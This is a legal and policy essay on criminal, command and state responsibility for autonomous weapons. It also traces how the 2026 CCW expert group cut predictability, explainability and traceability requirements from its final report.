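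### Recklessness and war crimes

A commander can be morally to blame and still not be guilty of a war crime. In law, recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Many legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires an offender to act with intent and knowledge. Knowledge of a consequence means awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007 an ICC chamber in the *Lubanga* case also accepted *dolus eventualis*, or knowingly accepting the risk of a consequence, but in 2009 another chamber rejected it in the *Bemba* case. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed the stricter reading in *Katanga*. A commander who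 knowingly took a 10 per cent risk of hitting a block of flats would therefore probably escape conviction for attacking civilians there.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was less strict, holding in *Galić* that "wilfully" attacking civilians could include doing so recklessly. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack at civilians, while the parallel crime in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury. The difference matters if an operator sees a weapon diving towards a bus and fails to stop it. Criminal liability for failing to act seems to fit only crimes defined by their results, so the operator may be easier to convict under a law modelled on the Protocol.

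In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes the responsibility gap as a situation in which no human has the state of mind that the crime requires. Courts could narrow the gap, but not close it, by accepting recklessness. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports Bo's view that people working with autonomous systems would often lack even the state of mind required by a lower standard, because autonomy changes what they know when they act. For example, the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could not consciously accept a risk that came from criteria they did not know.

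Transparency affects blame as well as safety. Commanders accused of being reckless about a weapon's faults can plead ignorance if they have not read an accurate account of those faults. If the law punished only recklessness, officers would have a reason not to ask. National law can remove that reason by imposing a duty to find out. American military law, for example, punishes negligent as well as deliberate dereliction of duty.

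When a staff officer approves 200 launches, a mistake is almost certain, but that does not satisfy Article 30 unless the decision to accept that risk was itself wrong. A stray bomb is also almost certain in any long air campaign, and courts do not treat every air force general as having intended to attack civilians.

Unpredictability might even give a deliberate criminal a defence. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) considers people who use a learning system to commit a crime. Such a person could argue that they hoped for civilian deaths but did not know that any would occur. This would be a perverse defence, since a sniper who aims at a civilian intends to kill even if the chance of a hit is only 10 per cent. But Article 30 requires knowledge as well as intent, so a defence lawyer could at least try this argument.

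Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, has argued that critics exaggerate the accountability gap for autonomous weapons, since human mistakes in war also go unpunished. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that such gaps are not inevitable for either humans or machines. Heller's comparison is fair, as the *Vincennes* case shows, but it is a better reason to punish all careless attacks than to tolerate a new source of them.

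### Commanders and states

Command responsibility looks like a promising way round the problem because it does not require a superior to have predicted a particular act. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) summarises the doctrine as three requirements: there must be a relationship between a superior and a subordinate, the superior must have known or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and the superior must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. At the ICC, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if they "should have known" of the crimes.

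Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the doctrine of command responsibility can cover autonomous weapons. As Spadaro describes their argument, a commander's control over such a weapon resembles control over troops, because the commander can withdraw it, replace it, or limit its area and targets. Spadaro replies that commanders can do all this with any weapon. The signs of control that the ICC looks for include the power to promote and discipline subordinates, which a commander cannot do with a munition.

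Spadaro also points out that the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and a machine cannot do that. Treating the weapon's crew as the subordinates does not help much, because if they did not intend to attack the bus, they committed no crime for which their superior could be responsible. The doctrine still applies where the crew are guilty. A general who learns that crews are deliberately launching munitions at crowded markets, and does nothing, may be liable for the next attack without having predicted its time or place.

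Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes looking for responsibility along the whole chain of command. This fits how such accidents happen better than searching for one culprit. A designer may have chosen poor criteria, a tester may have missed a common situation, and a general may have fielded the weapon too early. But several small faults do not necessarily add up to one serious offence. In the Tornado case, many people could have done better, but it is hard to say that any of them deserved punishment for two deaths.

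States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and a court would not usually need proof that anyone had a criminal state of mind. But it would still have to find that the state broke a rule, and the main rules on attacks depend on what the attacker could foresee. If everyone took every feasible precaution and the strike on the bus was unforeseeable, the state may not have broken the law either.

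A state can pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. *War Torts*, an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, argues for holding states accountable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, partly because no individual is directly liable if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Compensation would help victims and give states a financial reason to be careful, but it would not satisfy relatives who want to know which person decided that the risk was acceptable.

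### Are autonomous weapons like soldiers?

Officers have always given orders to people whose actions they cannot fully predict. Many Western armies do so on principle, through an approach called *mission command* that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. If commanders can responsibly give soldiers this freedom, why can they not give it to machines?

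The comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons works quite well for what a commander does before a strike. Armies train soldiers and test weapons, set limits on both, and can withdraw either if they perform badly.

The comparison between weapons and soldiers works much less well after something has gone wrong. If a well-trained soldier unexpectedly murders a prisoner, the soldier is guilty even if the commander is blameless. When a weapon does something equally unexpected, there is no soldier to blame. Treating a malfunctioning weapon in law like a soldier who had gone rogue would make matters worse because, as *War Torts* notes, the person who deployed it would be directly liable only for ordering the unlawful act or otherwise contributing to it.

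Spadaro lists further differences between soldiers and autonomous weapons. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense, basic morality, and the ability to apply a general rule to a new situation, and the threat of punishment deters some of those whom training does not persuade. A soldier sent to destroy tanks understands why, and does not need to be told separately not to attack buses. A general who wants to massacre a village needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, whereas a munition will attack whatever matches its target profile.

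An army that replaces soldiers with machines loses people who could object beforehand and answer for their actions later. This does not prove that machines would kill more civilians, because soldiers still commit atrocities, sometimes out of anger or fear that a machine would not feel.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but are too young to bear full responsibility. He writes that when armies of children kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. The Rome Statute nonetheless makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in hostilities, and in 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of doing so. Prosecutors did not have to show that he predicted what any child would do. States could similarly make it a crime to deploy a weapon whose effects its users cannot adequately foresee, which would put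 the blame on the decision to use it.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders take responsibility before a weapon acts by writing an advance control directive. The directive would record what an autonomous system may do when people cannot supervise it because it acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold their attention, or is one of too many to watch. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments doctors may give once the patient can no longer decide.

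The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would run the system through simulated missions, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones until people could follow them. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it suited, its authorised missions, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would separate the functions the manufacturer was responsible for from those the commander had authorised, and specify safety procedures and what the system must record. During a mission, the system would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the action authorised for the matching one. In Devitt's view, a commander who signed the directive without receiving all the relevant facts could not be morally responsible for the result.

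This would solve a problem of evidence. If a signed directive recorded a 10 per cent risk of striking a bus, the commander could not later claim not to have known about it. But a court could convict on that evidence only if it accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt.

The directive is less helpful with events that nobody foresaw. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank will perfectly follow the instructions for the wrong scenario. Devitt acknowledges this problem with the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has put up cardboard wheels, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. Devitt also reports that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. War is hardly easier to plan for, although designers can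 restrict a machine's actions more tightly than doctors can control an illness.

Another weakness of the medical comparison is that patients who sign a directive accept a risk to themselves, while a commander accepts one on behalf of civilians who have no say. The commander's signature can show who authorised the risk but cannot make it acceptable.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues use the same phrase for a broader proposal in *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026). They want it to replace "meaningful human control", because they see an "inherent conflict" between control and autonomy. A commander would state an intent, set limits and say when the machine must report back. The machine would then decide how to proceed, within behaviour that the armed forces had tested and certified. Hepworth and colleagues try to shape the machine's decisions through constraints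 and preferences rather than predict each action, which they think may be impossible.

The conflict they describe depends on their definition of control, which requires a human operator to have direct oversight and be able to intervene. A weapon operating out of contact doesn't allow this. But many people who ask for human control would count limits on targets, area and duration as part of it. The new scheme keeps such limits, so it partly keeps what these people mean by control, under a different name.

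Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a machine. Matthias and Sparrow could agree that the chain exists, but they doubt that it is fair to blame the people in it for what they could neither foresee nor control. Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability with the military unit as a whole, which may suit an army's internal procedures but does not establish whom a criminal court should try.

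The main example used by Hepworth and colleagues reveals a further problem. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital, and its commander has ordered it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards. They present this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's intent by relaxing one of the limits.

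A sensible human driver would probably have done this too. But a loitering munition that lost contact and widened its search area by 7 per cent on the same reasoning could kill people in a place its commander had never checked. The commander could accept responsibility afterwards, but would have had no chance to prevent the strike.

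## How have governments written these demands into rules, and why were they cut in 2026?

Commanders cannot easily take responsibility in advance for a weapon whose behaviour they can neither foresee nor understand. Several governments have recognised this in the rules for their own forces, and in 2026 they could have agreed on something similar internationally. A draft before the GGE called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates removed all four words in the first week of September, at the end of the group's three-year mandate.

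### What the United States and NATO ask of themselves

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 regulates the design of weapons as well as their testing. The 2023 version requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...". How transparent, auditable and explainable these must be depends on the consequences of a mistaken strike, and presumably also on who needs the explanation.

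The directive is an internal order. It binds the department's officials and the American armed forces, who pass its requirements on to manufacturers through contracts. It gives other states and the victims of a strike no right to an explanation, and the department can rewrite it, as President Trump told it to do in a June 2026 memorandum.

NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", calls for AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". Another covers reliability, but none has predictability in its title. The principles are political commitments, not law, and they don't apply to weapons without AI, such as the Harpy. But NATO decides by consensus, so the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Türkiye all agreed to them.

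Neither set of rules specifies how explainable a weapon must be. Words such as "appropriately" leave that to whoever applies the rule. This is tolerable inside an organisation, where superiors, lawyers and engineers can settle doubtful cases. Rival states have nobody to do this for them, so they have more reason to argue about the wording.

### From one rule on effects to four requirements

The Chair of the GGE on LAWS, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a version that prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

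That version covered much of what "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" mean without using those words. States were to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate its effects, that people understood its capabilities and limitations, and that its interface was understandable. They were also to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. States had to investigate incidents that might have broken the law, but nothing required their weapons to keep the records investigators would need.

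Earlier drafts had used some of the four words, and campaigners wanted them restored. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers pointed out their absence at an online consultation in January. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that nobody could adequately understand a weapon's effects without the qualities these words describe.

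The Chair included all four in his version of 5 June. On 7 July he circulated a draft of the group's final report, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Paragraph 39(c) of the draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable, and called for traceability and explainability.

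In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC said that paragraph 39(c) and the rule on effects together put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It urged states to keep both and to start negotiating a treaty in 2027 on the basis of the draft.

It also asked to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The December version had contained a similar restriction, but the Chair had since removed it. Losing that restriction probably matters more for predictability than restoring the word "predictable", because a warship or a tank is very unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike.

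At the start of August the Chair suggested further changes. He told delegates on 2 September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that he had deleted "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. He had also added a requirement that a weapon's effects, not just its operation, be predictable.

The July wording mainly required predictability of process, while the new wording also required predictability of outcome. Outcomes are usually much harder to predict, and the word "adequately" had allowed for this. The Chair wanted to make the paragraph clearer and more consistent, but he also gave its opponents a better argument against it.

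### Did delegates know what the words meant?

In the debate on 2 September, Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to help define them. India would accept "predictable" and "reliable" but not "explainable" or "traceable", because it did not know what the latter two would entail for the design of a weapon. Israel also found those two words unclear.

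They had a point, at least about "traceable". In the same statement, India proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life to keep terrorists from acquiring it. Those records would show where a weapon had been, but not why it had attacked something. Another United Nations transcript shows that, in the afternoon session, the British delegate had to explain that the word usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to the person accountable for it.

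The United Kingdom thought the draft would be clearer if it referred only to explainability. That wording would not cover a weapon's logs, which investigators would still want even if nobody could explain the weapon's choices.

Pakistan gave the clearest account of why the draft needed four words. People need predictability and reliability to judge before an attack whether it will be lawful, because they must be able to anticipate what the weapon will do, and the weapon must then do it consistently. Investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was responsible, because they must have records and be able to understand them. Italy added that people who understand how a system reaches its results can identify and correct its biases, and so prevent some unintended attacks.

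An exchange between Türkiye and the Chair supported Pakistan's account. Türkiye wanted to weaken a separate paragraph on individual accountability because it thought the law had not settled who was criminally responsible when a weapon selected a target by itself. The Chair replied that this difficulty was why the draft contained terms such as traceability and predictability. When the responsible person is hard to find, that is a reason to ask for better records rather than to weaken the duty to look for that person.

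### How much predictability were states asking for?

Türkiye also objected to deleting "adequately". It called absolute predictability "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and warned that a literal reader might take the new wording as a demand for a guarantee. It asked the Chair to restore the word or use a similar one, such as "sufficiently".

In its answer, Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable and denied asking for it, but insisted that a system still had to be predictable, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21).

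The two positions were fairly close. France, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom all supported a qualifier, and France said that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary. Norway thought that nobody reading the paragraph in good faith would think it demanded certainty, but was willing to consider adding a word to reassure the others. "Adequately predictable" would therefore have satisfied most of the governments that wanted the requirement and several that were worried about it.

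It would not have specified how much was adequate, but no single threshold could suit every kind of autonomous weapon. The directive and the NATO principles don't specify this either.

### Does the law have to contain the requirement already?

The United States objected for a different reason. Its delegate said that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such norm. The United States proposed instead that states test weapons and assess their reliability, so that people could understand the weapons' anticipated effects and comply with the rules on attack. This proposal kept reliability and something close to predictability, but dropped traceability and explainability.

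The American position is defensible as a reading of existing law, since the rules on attacks contain no separate duty to explain a weapon. A claim that the words are meaningless would be harder to defend, because the Pentagon already requires its own designers to provide explainable technology. The American position is still consistent, because a government may accept a standard that it can interpret, revise and waive for itself without wanting other governments to hold it to that standard.

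Supporters of the paragraph replied that the group's task went beyond repeating existing law. The ICRC and Ireland cited the 1996 protocol on mines, which belongs to the same convention. The protocol restates general rules that apply to all weapons, then adds restrictions on mines, including technical requirements for their design. No general rule of IHL prescribes how a mine should deactivate itself, but states agreed that a special rule was useful. Norway pointed out that paragraph 39(c) used "should", so it would not have been binding.

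The Philippines thought the basic division was between those who believed existing IHL was enough to govern autonomous weapons and those who thought such complex weapons might need further safeguards.

Utrecht University, speaking jointly with the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed a way around the dispute. It argued that other paragraphs already contained most of the substance: the rule on anticipating effects covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was largely missing, so Utrecht suggested a sentence asking states to "retain records such as operational logs".

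This was probably better drafting than a list of four adjectives, because an inspector can check whether a weapon keeps a log much more easily than whether it is "traceable". But the proposal would protect predictability only if the rule on anticipating effects remained.

China asked the Chair to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" for another reason. It wanted the text to respect states' jurisdiction and different military circumstances, and not interfere too deeply in their domestic affairs. It did not argue that the words were unclear or that no weapon could satisfy them. Better definitions would not have met this objection, and might have strengthened it, because a precise requirement leaves a government less room to decide for itself.

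### Three words, and some definitions

On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that removed "explainable" and kept the other three terms. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed parts of IHL, but said the paragraph was very important to many others.

Many delegations were ready to accept this version as a compromise. In the afternoon, as the United Nations transcript shows, Chile regretted the loss of explainability but was still prepared to join a consensus. The University of Nottingham's delegate objected that the paragraph was now incomplete and offered definitions of all four words:

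- **Traceability** means recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and being able to reconstruct them.
- **Reliability** means the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects.
- **Predictability** means reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
- **Explainability** means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

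The delegate said that engineers and regulators in AI and robotics already used these terms, including in binding law. The definitions answer most of Russia's question about what the terms mean. They distinguish keeping a record from understanding it, which the British proposal did not.

The definitions are less successful with predictability. That definition covers only the weapon's own outputs, behaviour and performance, so even a landmine would satisfy it. Only the definition of reliability mentions effects, and it covers only those that someone has already anticipated. Delegates who adopted these definitions would still have needed the separate rule on effects.

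### The rule on anticipating effects

That rule, paragraph 32 of the draft, drew two objections. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" and leave only the requirement that a weapon's effects can be limited. It noted that Article 51 of Additional Protocol I uses the word "limited" but not "anticipated". Israel also argued that unexpected things often happen on a battlefield. The law, it said, requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, but does not make a weapon's use depend on whether anyone can anticipate its effects.

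The United States said it could work with the ideas of limiting and anticipating effects, but considered the paragraph unclear and redundant, because another paragraph already required users of autonomous weapons to comply with IHL.

Israel's view that the rule created a new standard and the American view that it only repeated existing duties could not both be entirely right. The wording supports the American reading, because the phrase "as required by IHL" limits what attackers have to anticipate to what the law already demands. A commander who made a careful forecast that turned out to be wrong would not have broken the rule.

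But redundancy is a weak reason to remove a rule from a document that restates much existing law. A restatement can be useful when states disagree about how the law applies to a new kind of weapon, as they did here. Austria replied that the paragraph fully reflected existing obligations and had long been in the text without any delegation questioning it. Israel and the United States both said they had raised their concerns before, so Austria seems to have been wrong that no one had questioned the paragraph, whatever the merits of its legal argument.

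On 3 September, Russia proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report to the same paragraph. The passage would have required states to consider risks such as civilian casualties, unintended attacks and loss of control while designing and testing weapons, which is much less demanding than requiring them to be able to anticipate effects. The United States said it would also want significant changes, and the Chair postponed the discussion. After that, delegates worked on the most difficult paragraphs mostly in informal meetings.

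### What the final report kept

On the evening of Friday 4 September, the Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. The report is dated 4 September, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

When the final version became public on 14 September, Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found that none of the four words remained. The rule on anticipated effects was also gone. This is consistent with a statement Türkiye made a few hours before the adoption, recorded in another United Nations transcript. The paragraph on legal reviews had by then moved up one number since the previous day, as it would if the group had deleted an earlier paragraph.

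| Version | Rule on anticipating effects | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Included | None |
| June and July 2026 | Included | All four, with "adequately" |
| Chair's August suggestions | Included | All four, without "adequately", and covering effects |
| 3 September | Included, but disputed | Reliable, predictable and traceable |
| Final report | Removed | None |

The Chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, in a session transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. So the report still assumes that somebody will anticipate a weapon's effects, but it no longer prohibits using the weapon when nobody can.

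Hankyoreh 21 lists several other provisions that were cut from the June draft. They limited the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, prevented it from materially changing its targets or mission without human approval, required a review of modified weapons, and barred states from manufacturing weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The provision on mission changes may have been among the last to go, because Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that Friday.

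These cuts may be worse for people near a target than the loss of the four words, because limits on the number of attacks and on changes to the mission are easier to check than predictability in general.

The word order also changed. The June draft required "human judgement and control", while the final report refers to "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan had opposed the new order because it could suggest that a machine might exercise control. In a 2025 proposal, Pakistan described judgement as deciding whether an attack would be lawful, and control as the practical ability to act on that decision, for example by stopping the attack. On that view, a person with judgement but no control may recognise an illegal attack and be unable to prevent it.

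Moon Ah-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the meetings, told Hankyoreh 21 that the cuts had weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident. This is true of the future instrument, but the cuts did not repeal anything, because the elements were never binding. Additional Protocol I still requires its parties to verify targets and forecast civilian harm, and the Pentagon and NATO can still demand explainable systems.

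### Incoherent, undefined or unwelcome?

Hardly anyone in the published debates argued that an autonomous weapon could not be predictable. Türkiye came closest, but it asked to add an adverb to the text rather than delete the demands. The cut is therefore almost no evidence that the demands contradict autonomy.

Vagueness explains more of the cuts. The draft listed four technical words without defining them, and experienced delegations understood at least one of them in different ways. But the group had Nottingham's definitions and Utrecht's sentence on logs, and used neither. It also tolerated vagueness elsewhere, keeping "control" and "human judgement" after delegates had argued about them all week. It kept "understood" too, which is not obviously clearer than "predictable".

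The removal of the rule on effects is the best evidence that the demands were unwelcome. Israel thought "anticipated" set too strict a requirement, and did not complain that the word was unclear. China's appeal to sovereignty also had little to do with definitions. The Pentagon was already using similar words, so the American objection concerned what the law should require of states.

The objectors did not all want the same changes, however. India would have kept "predictable" and "reliable", and the Chinese, Israeli and American proposals would all have kept a reference to reliability. The public objections therefore do not explain why "reliable" disappeared with the other words. Delegates may have dropped the whole paragraph to save time, or traded it for something else in the informal meetings, but outsiders cannot tell which.

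The consensus rule also makes a deletion hard to interpret. Suppose that each of the convention's 128 parties is 99 per cent likely to accept a certain paragraph, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

so the paragraph would fail almost three times in four despite being acceptable to nearly everyone. Real governments influence one another, which makes the calculation too pessimistic, and many stay silent about paragraphs they dislike. But a deletion under this rule shows only that at least one state cared enough to insist, or that others expected it to. It says little about how many states agreed, and nothing about whether they were right.

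The most likely explanation is that a few militarily important states did not want these demands in an international text, and loose drafting made them easier to remove. Supporters could have prevented some of the damage by defining the words earlier and keeping "adequately", but they probably could not have satisfied a government that objected to any outside standard for the design of its weapons.

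### The Review Conference

By the time the treaty's parties met in November, a majority of them had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported in March that the number of states ready to do so had risen from over 40 to over 70. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of the 128. When these states said they were ready, the text either still contained the stronger rules or was about to regain them.

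Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that the agreed text was well below its expectations, and blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on the text, and argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle anything. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It also wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

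The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

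The parties instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Leaving the legal form open may make it easier to restore some of what the group cut, because a government that rejects a binding duty to field explainable weapons might accept it as a recommendation. It could also make this harder, if governments resist every strong sentence in case the text later becomes law. Türkiye did something like this in September, when it insisted on recording that the elements created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

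The GGE recommended its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so any state can propose the four words again. The group will still work by consensus, so the states that opposed them could still block them. A duty to keep operational logs may be the easiest part to recover. Nobody objected to Utrecht's sentence in the session where it was proposed, and keeping a log does not require anyone to predict what will happen on a battlefield.
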